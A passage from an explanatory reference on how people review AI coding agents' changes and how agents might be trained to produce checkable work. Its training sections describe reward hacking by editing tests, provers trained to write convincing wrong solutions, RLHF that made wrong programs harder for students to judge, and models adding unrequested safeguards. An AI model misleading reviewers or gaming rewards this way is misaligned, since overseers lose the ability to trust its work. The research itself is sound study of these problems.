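A reviewer has to know what exists outside the change to catch duplicated code. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) measured how often reviewers use such knowledge. It covers 92,042 human comments on agents' code in 2,034 projects from December 2024 to September 2026, so it includes much newer agents than AIDev does. A program checked whether each comment named a file, function or other item that already existed in the project but wasn't part of the change. For example, after an agent edited a file in a note-taking app, the reviewer's whole comment was "Use rootedParentOf util function", which referred to a function in a file the agent hadn't touched.

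About 6.5% of the comments named something outside the change. The program missed many references and wrongly counted a few others, and correcting for both would raise the share to roughly 9%. When Farrag looked up the same names in unrelated projects of similar size, only 1.1–1.4% of comments matched, so coincidence explains little of the result.

Comments that pointed outside the change were more common in larger projects. Each tenfold increase in the number of code files multiplied the odds of such a comment by 1.35 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 1.59). If such comments made up 5% of the total in a project with 300 code files, the predicted share in a project with 3,000 would be about 6.6%. The rise seems to occur mostly between small and medium-sized projects, and the estimates for the largest projects are too imprecise to show whether it continues.

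Farrag hypothesized that agents would need more of these pointers as a project grows, because an agent sees only part of the project. But comments on human changes rose with project size at a similar rate, and the small extra rise for agents in the main analysis disappeared in some of the other analyses. A simpler explanation is that larger projects contain more for a reviewer to mention.

The study counts the suggestions reviewers made, which may be far fewer than the changes needed. For example, a reviewer who doesn't know that a theatre's code already has a refund function won't tell the agent to use it.

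## Review inside software companies

An open-source reviewer who knows a project well can point an agent to code it has overlooked. Companies employ people who know their code this well and, unlike projects run by volunteers, can tell them to spend more time on review. Company records also link code to the tasks managers asked for, which makes it possible to check whether more code leads to more finished work. But few companies publish such records, and those that do often sell AI tools or software for measuring engineers' work.

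### How the Harvard study works

The best evidence comes from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), a paper by two Harvard economists. It uses records from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks the activity of engineering teams. The records combine coding activity on GitHub with calendars and Jira, a program where teams list tasks and mark them finished. The August 2026 version covers 718 firms and about 300 million events from January 2021 to March 2026. Jellyfish checked the manuscript for confidential information but not for its scientific content.

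A firm that starts using agents may write more code the next year for some other reason, such as a new product. Chen and Stratton therefore used a staggered difference-in-differences design, which compares the change at firms that have adopted agents with the change over the same period at firms that haven't. Suppose one firm adopts agents in June, and its output rises from 100 pull requests a month to 130. Over the same months, a second firm that doesn't adopt agents until January goes from 100 to 107. The design uses the second firm's growth to estimate how much the first would have grown without agents, so the estimated effect is 23 pull requests a month. The design is called "staggered" because firms adopt agents at different times, so the second firm can serve as a comparison until it adopts them too.

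This design works only if the two firms would have followed similar paths without agents. Chen and Stratton argue that the timing of adoption depends largely on how long each firm takes over security checks, legal approval and pilots, which has little to do with how fast the firm is growing. That is reasonable, but a firm about to start a big project might speed up the approvals. A firm might also tighten its review rules when agents arrive, and the estimated effect of the agents would then include the effect of the new rules.

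The study counts a whole firm as having adopted agents, even if many of its developers hardly use them. In an earlier post, Chen and Stratton dated a firm's adoption of AI from its first business licence for GitHub Copilot or Cursor. The study's averages therefore probably understate the effect on a team that gives most of its coding to agents.

### More code, but little more finished work

Chen and Stratton revised the paper in November, using data up to August 2026. The table compares the two versions. Its August figures for review come from an AI-written news article, Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026). Its November figures for review come from Woodruff's essay *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026).

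| Effect of adopting agents | August version (718 firms) | November version (655 firms) |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +36% |
| Finished Jira tasks | Small rise, not significant | +13.7%, borderline significant |
| Review time | +49% | +56% |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +39% |

The August version found no significant rise in finished work and ruled out an increase of more than 12%. The November estimate is higher than 12%. More capable agents in the extra five months may explain the difference, though the set of firms also changed. The claim that agents add nothing to finished work is therefore out of date, but finished work still grew only about a third as much as code did.

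One possible explanation is that agents let teams take on bigger tasks, so a similar number of finished tasks represents more work. Chen and Stratton tested this in the August version by training a model to predict how long each task would take an engineer. The average predicted length didn't change. The test can't detect useful work that never appears in Jira, such as a small repair an engineer asks an agent to make in passing.

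Other data show the same gap between coding activity and finished work. Pipeline Mag describes a working paper by Demirer, Musolff and Yang on more than 500,000 GitHub developers, which found that autonomous agents raised the number of saved edits by 240%, but the number of projects by only 80% and of released versions by only 30%. O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck* cites data on 28 million test runs from CircleCI, which sells automated testing. Activity rose sharply on the separate copies of the code where developers try things out, while the flow of work into the main version was flat or falling.

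A gap like this could arise without any problem in review, for instance if much of the extra code was useless. The argument that review is the bottleneck depends on what happened to the pull requests. AI tools don't seem to slow review in general. According to AI Engineer, which runs conferences for developers, an earlier Jellyfish analysis of about 20 million pull requests from June 2024 onwards found that teams using more AI submitted more changes and merged them sooner. At that time, autonomous agents wrote less than 2% of the changes.

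### Signs that reviewers are still reading

After the firms in the Harvard study adopted coding agents, reviews became longer and reviewers sent more changes back to their authors. The opposite would probably have happened if reviewers had begun to approve agents' changes unread. Before adoption, reviewers asked for revisions to 13% of pull requests. According to Pipeline Mag, adoption raised that share by 12 percentage points, to about 25%. The number of pull requests also rose, so a firm that used to send back 13 out of every 100 would now send back about 31 out of 123.

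The longer review times are weaker evidence, because they include time when a change sits untouched. The November version separates waiting from active review. Woodruff reports that changes waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer and that the active review then took 58.5% longer. The second figure probably includes more than reading time, because GitHub records when people comment, revise and approve, but not when they read. A review therefore also looks longer if the author takes two days to make a correction.

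Estimates of how people divided their time suggest a smaller change. Review labour rose by 43.4%, while coding labour fell by 22.7%. Since the number of pull requests rose by 36% and the number of lines by 44%, review labour increased by about 6% per pull request and was almost unchanged per line. These ratios are rough because Chen and Stratton estimated each effect separately. The figures fit better with reviewers reading about as hard as before, and finding more to object to, than with Woodruff's conclusion that the typical firm responded to agents "by reading harder".

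People may account for little of the rise in comments. Pipeline Mag reports that AI review tools wrote 23.3% of review comments. If a batch of pull requests used to get 100 comments, all from people, a 35% rise would bring the total to 135. If AI tools wrote 23.3% of those, people wrote about 104. AI tools are less likely to explain the extra requests for revision. They appeared on only 10.8% of pull requests, so they would have had to request changes nearly every time to account for most of a 12-point rise.

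Reviewers may be sending back more changes because agents' drafts are worse, and Chen and Stratton's model of software production can explain the bottleneck this way. Reviewers may also have become stricter. A junior engineer told Chen and Stratton that the engineer's company had begun to require a senior engineer's approval for AI-generated code after such code caused outages. Better agents would remove the first cause but not necessarily the second.

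None of this shows how many defects reviewers catch. The November version found no significant change in bug reports per developer, and Woodruff argues that reviewers must therefore be stopping the extra defects in agents' drafts. Plausibly they are, but automated tests may have stopped many of those defects. The main evidence that the drafts are worse is that reviewers send more of them back. Bug reports can also lag by months. Woodruff adds that firms willing to pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most, and that a count of bug reports is a poor measure of serious outages.

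Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring other software, reports in *30 to 70 PRs a Day* that merges on its busiest weekdays rose from about 30 to about 74, and that by June 2026 AI had written at least 82.6% of its new code. Incidents grew roughly in line with the number of changes, so each change was about as safe as before, but customers would have run into more than twice as many problems.

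### Why firms can't simply add reviewers

The firms in the Harvard study moved existing staff into review instead of hiring reviewers. The August version found no significant change in employment, and Pipeline Mag reports that the share of workers who review code rose by 14%. But people may not be much use as reviewers of code that is new to them. In the November data, 82.8% of reviews came from a person who already knew the code. The junior engineer who described the new approval rule worked on a project where only one senior engineer could approve changes. That person had time to look about once a week, so hiring more junior engineers would have made the queue longer.

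Chen and Stratton used their model to project software output over the next five years. If review continues at its current pace, output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as much as coding does, output rises by 341.4%. The exact figures deserve little weight because they are projected so far ahead from a period in which agents changed every few months. The difference between them still gives managers a strong reason to want faster review.

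Woodruff worries about how companies will get faster approvals. A company can help people understand changes faster, perhaps with smaller changes and better tests. It can also let more changes through automatically, or set a target for approval times that people then meet. All of these reduce the average approval time, so a chart showing that reviews for the theatre now take one hour instead of six wouldn't reveal whether anyone had thought about the customer who buys tickets for two shows.

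### Meta's growing backlog

Reviewers at Meta are falling behind. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of significant lines of code in the average change landed by a person rose by 105.9% in a year. The number of changes per developer rose by 51%, and agents accounted for more than 80% of that growth. Over the same year, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

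Multiplying the two increases gives about 3.1 times as much code per developer (2.059 × 1.51). This is approximate because the size figure covers only changes that a person landed, while the count may include others. But the result is close to the tripling in the earlier example, where defect density had to fall by more than four-fifths to keep the number of escaped defects from rising.

The falling share of changes reviewed within 24 hours shows that reviewers are short of time, but not that they are less careful, since they can read a change as carefully after three days as after an hour. People at Meta still revise many of the changes that agents write. One internal tool, which handles routine jobs such as deleting unused code, was landing about 3,000 changes a week, and 41% of those included revisions by a person.

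These are also before-and-after figures with no comparison group, so they include the effects of anything else that changed at Meta that year. Adams and colleagues give these figures as their reason for building a system that approves low-risk changes without a person. They therefore have some interest in showing that human reviewers can't keep up, though the company would have little reason to invent a backlog.

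### Thirty thousand merges a day at Anthropic

Anthropic (2026) reports that it merged an average of about 2,500 changes a day in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day in September. Reviewing 30,000 changes a day for ten minutes each would take 5,000 hours, or a full eight-hour day for 625 people. A reviewer who reads 200 lines an hour would get through only about 33 lines in ten minutes.

The September figure seems to describe the busiest days. In *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, the software developer Willison (2026) describes a chart from the company showing about 17,000 merges a day in early September and a peak of 30,401 on the 9th. Reviewing 17,000 changes for ten minutes each would still take about 2,800 hours a day, compared with about 420 at May's rate.

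Anthropic also switched to a new code review system during these months. If the new system encourages engineers and agents to submit work in smaller pieces, merges could rise faster than the amount of code. But the switch can't explain all of the growth. By mid-July the new system had almost completely replaced the old one and was handling 6,000 to 8,000 merges on a weekday, and that count more than doubled again by early September. Willison guesses that more powerful models were a key factor.

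Anthropic's statements suggest that people closely read only some of its code. Two members of the Claude Code team said in an interview Willison published that people still review critical changes to Claude Code, while automated review increasingly handles the product's "outer layers". On a theatre's website, for example, a similar split would have an engineer read changes to the payment code and a model check changes to the page of opening times. An agent that staff can call on in the company's chat channels lands 65% of the team's product pull requests.

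Models check the rest in several ways. Anthropic said in June that an automated Claude reviewer examines proposed changes before they are merged. The company also makes heavy use of adversarial review, in which a model tries to find flaws in the work. Willison quotes Anthropic as saying that this is very effective but can be "myopic", and that skilled engineers had to stop Claude from making systems needlessly complex to guard against hypothetical problems. Anthropic gives its agents written security guidelines and tells them to run a security review on their own code. When an agent discovers a new kind of bug, the team adds it to the guidelines.

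This work hasn't made review easy. Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Claude Code, said in a June 2026 talk reported by O'Reilly that writing code and tests rarely slowed the team any more, but verification, code review and security now did. Daily merges were then a fraction of their September level. An outsider can't judge how much human review remains without knowing how many of the 30,000 changes count as critical and how long people spend on those.

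### Whether changes are getting bigger

Code changes at Meta doubled in size, but Pipeline Mag reports that the Harvard study found no significant change in the size of pull requests. The study's main results are consistent with that report. In the August version, lines of code rose by 30% and pull requests by 23%, so lines per pull request rose by about 6% (1.30 ÷ 1.23 = 1.06). The November figures give the same result. These are ratios of separate estimates, but they make a doubling unlikely.

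Jellyfish, which supplied the data, has reported more growth than that. Its *Better Code, or Just Bigger?* analyzed millions of pull requests from more than 500 companies and found that AI-assisted ones were 18% larger. Faros AI's figures are higher still. According to *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved*, Faros's June 2025 report covered more than 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams and linked heavy use of AI to pull requests that were 154% larger. The later Faros figure quoted at the start of this reference was 51%.

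The biggest increase in pull request size comes from a company that compared two of its own projects. *We 3.5x'd Our Pull Requests with AI* reports that the average pull request was 3.5 times as large in the later project, where Claude wrote all the code, as in the earlier one, where developers wrote it with some help from autocomplete and ChatGPT.

| Source | What it compared | Growth in size of changes |
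|---|---|---|
| Chen and Stratton | Firms with agents and firms without, over time | About 6% (implied) |
| Jellyfish | Teams with high and low use of AI | 18% |
| Faros AI, 2025 | Teams with high and low use of AI | 154% |
| Adams and colleagues | Meta and Meta a year earlier | 106% |
| *We 3.5x'd Our Pull Requests with AI* | Two projects at one company | 250% |

The findings differ partly because they count different developers' changes. The Harvard study averages over a whole firm, including developers who don't use agents. If agents write a third of a firm's changes and those changes are 18% larger, the firm's average rises by only 6%. At the other extreme, the last project in the table had no hand-written code. The Harvard study also excludes any growth that also occurred at firms without agents, while Meta's figure includes it.

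Teams that use AI heavily may differ from other teams in ways that have nothing to do with AI. A team starting a new product writes a lot of code in large pieces and may also be the most eager to try agents. That could inflate the Jellyfish and Faros figures. The two-project comparison has the same weakness, since no two projects require the same work.

The average size of a change can also rise without any change becoming much harder to read. In the two-project comparison, the smallest pull requests had almost disappeared. Suppose a team submits five changes of 10 lines and five of 200, an average of 105. If an agent folds each small edit into one of the larger changes, five changes of 210 lines remain. The average has doubled, but the team has written no more code and the largest change has grown by only 5%. However, a single-purpose change of 10 lines is easier for a reviewer to check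 than the same edit mixed in with 200 other lines.

The Harvard study is the best guide to a typical firm's first months with agents, which brought many more changes of about the same size. It is a less useful guide to a firm where agents write nearly everything. Meta's doubling may be more typical there, and reviewers would have to deal with changes that are both larger and more numerous.

### What developers say about reviewing AI's code

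Surveys can show whether reviewers think they understand what they approve, which activity records can't. In November 2026, LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, released a survey sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review. It surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe, of whom 325 completed the survey. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.

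The other 74% may still have understood the code, since they would include anyone who was only fairly confident. Confidence is also a poor measure of understanding, as the experiment with planted defects showed. The 26% figure is better evidence of unease than of failure, and an engineer who feels uneasy about a change may read it more carefully.

In the same survey, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that those agents wrote. Only 14% said their organisations consistently applied clear standards for reviewing AI-generated code. CodeRabbit benefits if companies believe that review is overwhelmed. The sample was small and self-selected, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general, though the bottleneck finding agrees with the Harvard data.

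The share of changes that companies merge without any review is harder to establish. Faros AI found a 31.3% rise in unreviewed merges among teams that use more AI, but the share can't be calculated from that without a starting level. A rise of that size could take a company from 10% to 13%, or from 40% to 53%. If the rise is in the number of unreviewed merges, the share might have fallen, because heavy users of AI usually merge more changes in total. Someone may also have looked at a change that has no record of review, as the open-source data showed.

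DX, another company that sells tools for measuring developers' work, surveyed a much larger sample of 121,000 developers at more than 450 companies. *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* reports that 92.6% used AI coding tools at least once a month. This figure doesn't measure how carefully people review. It suggests that studies like the Harvard one will get harder to do, because there may soon be hardly any firms without AI to compare with.

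For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, the largest survey about review itself, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 people and surveyed 2,590 at a large multinational software company. The researchers work at Microsoft, according to Pipeline Mag's *AI Review Bots Didn't Shorten the Pull Request Queue, Microsoft Study Finds* (2026). One developer said they now did many more reviews because changes "come in very, very quickly". Reviewers also complained about the size of changes and about colleagues who took too little responsibility for the code they submitted.

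Developers who used AI to help with review generally said it made their reviews faster and better. Yet they were no less likely than others to have trouble keeping up with the number of pull requests. The tools may not save enough time, since someone still has to decide whether the design makes sense. But teams with the longest queues have the most reason to turn on an AI reviewer, so the tools could be helping them even though the survey found no difference.

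## Training models to produce work people can check

Reviewers can only read what agents give them. Better training could make agents' changes easier to check before they reach anyone's queue.

Companies train coding agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program or a person gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely.

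### What a reward leaves out

Rewarding an agent for passing tests is convenient because a computer can check the result in seconds. Suppose an agent finds two fixes for the theatre's double charges, one of 12 clear lines and one of 90 tangled lines across six files. If both pass the tests, they earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour the clear one. Tests also can't show how the agent arrived at its fix. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) notes that an agent can earn the reward by looking up the original project's solution or by editing the tests.

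Training an agent on human approval gives it some reward for readable code, because reviewers tend to prefer it. But a wrong change that a reviewer approves by mistake gets the same reward as a correct one. Training therefore discourages obvious flaws more than hidden ones, which can make the agent's remaining mistakes harder to see, even if the agent has no intention to deceive.

### A strong prover and a weak verifier

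*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known attempt to train models for legibility. The researchers, then at OpenAI, used grade-school maths word problems and models from the GPT-4 family, which are now very old.

OpenAI researchers first trained a model only to get the right answer. It became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer and it began solving each problem in several ways. Eventually its solutions became largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right. According to OpenAI's summary of the research, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when judging these solutions as when judging less optimised ones.

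The researchers then set up a game between two models. A strong model, the prover, writes solutions, and a weak model, the verifier, rates how likely each one is to be correct. In the main experiment, the verifier's initial training had used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's.

The prover plays either a helpful or a sneaky role on each problem. In both roles, it earns reward for solutions that the verifier rates highly, but the solutions must be correct in the helpful role and wrong in the sneaky role.

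In each round, the researchers first train the verifier to rate correct solutions higher than incorrect ones. They then train the prover in both roles against that verifier, until its sneaky solutions are about as convincing as its helpful ones. They add the new solutions to the verifier's training data and start the next round with fresh copies of both models. A trick that fooled the verifier in one round is therefore less likely to work in the next.

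The sneaky solutions became subtler over the rounds. An early one included the false equation 5 × 9 = 36. A later one calculated the paint needed for three rooms. It had the right total area, 1,150 square feet, and the right coverage, 400 square feet per gallon, but gave 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. This error raised the purchase from three gallons to four, and each flatmate's share from $75 to $100.

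Small details of the reward mattered. In the version that worked best, any solution that the verifier found less convincing than average received a fixed penalty, whichever role had written it. When the reward instead gave priority to being right (or wrong, for the sneaky role), the two roles developed styles that were easy to tell apart. The researchers suspect that the verifier then learned to recognise the style instead of checking the working. A verifier for code could similarly learn to judge formatting if the good examples happened to be more neatly formatted.

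### What people could check, and what it cost

Kirchner and colleagues collected 15,983 judgments from 75 contractors, who had up to 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. Over the rounds, the contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. The game kept the solutions legible while the model improved. By the end, the prover solved far more problems than the original model, yet the contractors judged its solutions about as well as the original model's.

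The prover still solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correct answers, a loss the researchers call the legibility tax. OpenAI reports that the game achieved half the improvement of correctness-only training. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put accuracy at about 60% for the prover and 80% for the model trained only for correctness.

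A less accurate model also gives reviewers more mistakes to catch. Suppose each model does 100 tasks at those rates. The more accurate model gets 20 wrong, and if reviewers catch 40% of those mistakes, 12 get through. The more legible model gets 40 wrong, so reviewers would have to catch 70% of its mistakes to let only 12 through. Even then, the team would have 20 fewer correct results. Easier review alone doesn't justify the lower accuracy, but the tradeoff could be worthwhile if the agent can redo rejected work with little time or compute.

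The comparison may exaggerate the game's benefit, because the model trained only for correctness produced its least legible solutions late in training. The researchers acknowledge that they could have stopped earlier and had a less accurate but more legible model. A fairer test would compare the game-trained model with a correctness-only model stopped at the same accuracy.

The evidence that sneaky solutions also became harder for people to judge is weaker. It comes from a pilot in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month, so the measured decline in their accuracy could be too small if they improved with practice, or too large if they got tired.

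### Separating the solution from the explanation

Part of the tax may arise because the prover has to work out its answer in a form that a much weaker model can follow. Kim and Lee separated solving from explaining. They trained one model, the solver, only to get correct answers, and another, the translator, to rewrite the solver's work so that a weak verifier could check it. The translator had to keep the solver's answer.

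The solver got 57.0% of test problems right and the translator 56.9%, so translation barely reduced accuracy. A model trained with the ordinary game got only 22.3%. That is a much larger loss of accuracy than in the original study, but the ordinary game may have done badly partly because its prover could not reason before writing its solution. The models were again small and old, and nobody tested whether people found the translations easier to check.

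One model could write a working code change and another could rewrite it to be easier to read. This would be harder than translating maths solutions, where a program can immediately confirm that the final answer is the same. A rewritten change to the theatre's payment code has to behave the same way for every customer, but tests cover only some of the cases, so the second model could introduce a defect that they miss.

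### When training makes wrong code look right

In the prover-verifier game, the verifier learns from the solutions that fooled it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when the judge's weaknesses stay the same. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce work that people rate highly. The study covered programming and questions about long texts.

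Because the researchers didn't have enough human ratings of programs to train on, they imitated how people check code. In a pilot, people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded a small coding model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, out of an average of 34. This reward correlated with people's verdicts almost as strongly as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.59, compared with 0.63).

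Ten students with Python experience then judged programs from before and after the training, without knowing which were which. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Students' verdicts that were wrong | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Wrong programs that students approved | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of programs that students approved rose by 14.3 percentage points after the training, but the programs were barely more likely to be correct. The students spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds on average, compared with 540), so lack of effort doesn't explain this.

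The wrong programs had also become harder to read, with more complicated logic and fewer helper functions (small named pieces of code that each do one job). In one example, the original model's wrong program had a separate function called "check", where a reader could find the error. The trained model's program for the same problem had no helper functions, only nested loops and conditions. Students who couldn't follow such code relied on their own tests, which the wrong programs tended to pass. In this example, the trained model's program passed every test the student wrote but only 27% of the official ones. The original model's program passed 58% of the official tests but failed the first one a student tried.

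When Wen and colleagues used the full set of tests as the reward, the model's programs became more accurate, and its wrong programs misled people far less often. Better tests can therefore help reviewers even if the reward doesn't measure readability.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that much of the effect the study found may be due to bugs that made the training unrealistic. For the programming task, the training software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. It also limited programs to 384 tokens (words or pieces of words), which could have encouraged the model to write dense code. When Chandna and colleagues fixed similar faults in one of the question-answering experiments, training made the model more accurate and no longer taught it to exploit the reward.

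They didn't rerun the programming experiment or the tests with people, and they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the programming result. Wen and colleagues replied that flawed rewards were part of the design. The study shows that training can make wrong code harder to judge, but it involved only ten students and an unusually weak reward, so it provides little evidence of how often this happens in the training of today's agents.

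### Rewarding small edits

Newer work has trained models to make changes easier to review, mostly by keeping them small. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, planted small bugs in short Python functions so they knew the smallest possible repair. Even strong models often changed far more than they needed to. In one case, a one-line change would have fixed the bug, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, mostly to guard against problems not mentioned in the task.

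The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with this reward for each repair that passed its tests:

**reward = 0.1 − excess edit**

The excess edit is roughly the share of the function that the model changed beyond what the smallest repair required. A repair that failed its tests scored −0.2, and a working repair scored lower than that if its excess edit was above 0.3.

The combined reward led to a lower average excess than a reward for correctness alone (0.050 versus 0.189), and more repairs passed (78.2% versus 73.5%). The model did no worse on a separate programming benchmark. On real bugs in Java, a language not used in this training, it made smaller edits and fixed about as many bugs as before, only about 7%.

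Training the model to produce work that is easier to check did not reduce its performance here, but the tasks were unusually favourable because the smallest repair was always a correct one. The functions averaged about ten lines, so the experiment provides little evidence about week-long tasks.

Three experienced developers compared pairs of working repairs. In 94.8% of the pairs where they reached a majority view, they found the smaller edit easier to review. This supports using edit size as a measure of review effort, but the developers weren't looking for defects. Across a wide range of leading models, an instruction to keep as much of the original code as possible cut the average excess from 0.195 to 0.131 and slightly increased the share of repairs that passed.

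Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *CROCODIL*, trained another small model to edit functions that a different model had written in the programming language Rust. Training roughly halved the size of its edits and generally increased the share that passed every test. But about 20% of the trained model's answers made no change. It also left some necessary edits undone, such as updating a name throughout a function after that name had changed in the rest of the project.

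The reward, which multiplies a score for small edits by a score for working code, helps explain why. A function that the model leaves alone gets almost full marks for size. If it still compiles, it earns 0.2 for compiling and 0.4 for passing the tests it already passed, or about 0.6 in total. A perfect edit as large as the developer's original edit earns about 0.75, and a perfect edit twice that size earns about 0.6. A model that is unsure how to do the task can therefore score as well by leaving the code alone as by making a correct but bulky edit. Giving no reward unless the requested feature works would stop rewarding unchanged code, but it would make it harder for a weak model to learn from partial successes.

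Little published work goes further than this. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) lists readability among the goals a reward can reflect. But the systematic review *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) found no well-documented study that used a learned measure of readability as a reward and then checked the result with an independent measure. Neither of the two experiments on small edits tested whether people caught more defects in the trained model's work. AI companies may have tried more than they have published.

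### What a reviewability reward could measure

Models rewarded for reviewability also need to be rewarded for working code. *Beyond Passing Tests* describes models that were rewarded only for code quality and learned to submit empty code or only comments, which score very well on automatic quality checks.

The size of a change is the easiest thing to measure, but the smallest change is often the wrong one. Greying out the theatre's payment button takes less code than making the server recognise repeated payments. An agent could also leave out tests to save lines, or split one large change into ten small ones that make sense only together. Comparing the agent's change with a developer's, as Zhong and colleagues did, helps prevent some of these problems, but only on tasks that a person has already done well.

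Rewarding models for changes that people review quickly would be risky. In the earlier experiment with planted defects, people spent less time on the tasks where they missed the defect, so a reward for speed could favour changes that reassure people rather than help them find defects. Measuring how long people take to reach a correct verdict would be safer, but it requires changes whose defects are already known and a lot of reviewers' time. The maths study's judgments took up to 200 hours at 45 seconds each, and the same number of 20-minute code reviews could take more than 5,000 hours.

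During training, a weaker model could stand in for the human reviewer. After an agent submits a change, a program would plant defects in some copies of it, and the agent would receive a higher reward if the weaker model could identify the altered copies. The agent could game this by repeating every important value in a comment. If the code ignores repeated payments for 60 seconds and a comment gives the same number, changing the number in the code creates an obvious mismatch. The weaker model could then detect the defect without checking whether the 60-second rule might also ignore a legitimate second payment from a customer who buys tickets for two shows within a minute.

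A deeper problem with planted defects is that they usually contradict the rest of the change, whereas an agent that has misunderstood the request may write code, tests and comments that agree with each other but are all wrong. Prover-verifier games avoid this problem by having a model write entire solutions that are wrong. But in both studies described above, a single model learned both the helpful and sneaky roles, so a coding agent trained this way would also have practised writing convincing bad code. A company could use separate models for the two roles and keep the sneaky one out of its product.

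A reward could also measure how well the agent's description matches its code. Agents' descriptions already scored well on simple measures of this in the open-source data, so there may be little left to gain. A description can also match the code without being useful. It may be so vague that it is hard to contradict, such as "improves payment handling", or it may summarize every line and still leave out the consequence that matters. A better reward would depend on whether someone who has read only the description can correctly answer questions about what the code does, such as what happens when a customer pays twice in a minute. The answers can be checked by running the code. The agent shouldn't know the questions in advance, or it will write descriptions that answer only those.

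Whatever reward it uses, a company should keep at least one measure out of training, such as how many known defects people find in a sample of the agent's changes. If the reward keeps rising but people don't find more of these defects, the agent is probably gaming the reward. Researchers seldom check for such side effects. Only 15 of the 124 studies counted in *Beyond Passing Tests* measured code qualities other than those they were trying to improve.

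### From weak models to people

Using a weak model as the judge makes sense only if work that it can check is also easier for people to check. The maths study is the main evidence for this, and its researchers were surprised by how well the benefit carried over to people. But when they rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, with no helpful or sneaky roles, the verifier became somewhat harder to fool while people's accuracy did not improve significantly. This result is only a warning sign because it comes from the flawed pilot.

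The verifier's size also matters. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, training became unstable and the solutions turned into repetitive nonsense. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that better settings would have fixed both problems. Nobody knows what size of verifier would best stand in for an engineer reviewing payment code.

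A weak model and a person also struggle with different things. A model can read a 3,000-line change without getting tired, so it may penalise length less than a person would. Small models are especially bad at noticing what is missing from a change, and a verifier that never sees an omission can't reward an agent for making it visible. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) raises the further difficulty that each step in written reasoning can follow smoothly from the last while the whole skips something that only a strong model could fill in.

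*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that research on checking models' work generally either uses the checking to train a model or assumes that the checker makes no mistakes. A reviewer with six changes to read before a three o'clock release is likely to miss defects. A useful experiment would train an agent with a weak model as its checker, then give the agent's changes to working engineers with realistic deadlines and count the defects they catch.

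### Whether the cost grows with difficulty

No study here measures how the legibility tax changes as tasks get harder. Kirchner and colleagues used one fairly easy set of problems, but they found that training for correctness alone damaged legibility most on problems the model couldn't reliably solve. Review matters most on those problems because more of the answers are wrong.

The tax could grow because some good solutions are hard to explain to a weaker judge. An agent might find a very fast way to sort millions of ticket orders that only a specialist could follow. If it had to use a method any engineer could check, its code might be slower, or it might fail the task. As agents improve and reviewers stay the same, more of the best solutions could be too hard for reviewers to follow. This is partly the informed oversight problem again, since the agent may know why its method works while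 the reviewer has no way to tell.

However, some hard tasks can be done with easy-to-read code. Adding season tickets to the theatre's website might take a person a week, mostly because many ordinary pieces have to fit together. An agent can do the difficult thinking first, then write those pieces clearly, much as the translator rewrote the solver's answers with almost no loss of accuracy. This loss is therefore likely to be small for most everyday software and larger for specialised work such as encryption, where a clear layout doesn't replace the knowledge needed to judge the method.

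## Limits on size, required plans and checkable specifications

However an agent was trained, the people who receive its work can refuse anything they can't check. They can also limit the size of a change, ask for a plan first, or require the contributor to explain the code. Open-source projects have tried these rules most publicly, because strangers can send them code and the maintainers often review it in their spare time.

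### The OCaml case

In November 2025 the developer Joel Reymont submitted a change of about 13,000 lines to the programming language OCaml. It would have let a debugger, a tool for pausing a program and inspecting it, follow OCaml programs on a Mac. Reymont described the work in *Native debugging for macOS (written by Claude, mostly)*, a discussion on the OCaml forum. Claude wrote most of the code over several days, OpenAI's Codex reviewed it and wrote roughly the last tenth, and Reymont wrote none. The tests passed, and Reymont claimed to understand the implementation and offered to deal with any problems.

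At 200 lines an hour, one careful reading would take 65 hours. The code's origin was also in question. Another developer said that it looked largely like a copy of work in OxCaml, Jane Street's variant of OCaml, and that people were already bringing that work across. Reymont had an AI compare the two, and it reported substantial differences. When someone asked why some of the files named a different developer as their author, Reymont replied, "Beats me. AI decided to do so and I didn't question it" (quoted in joshua stein, 2025).

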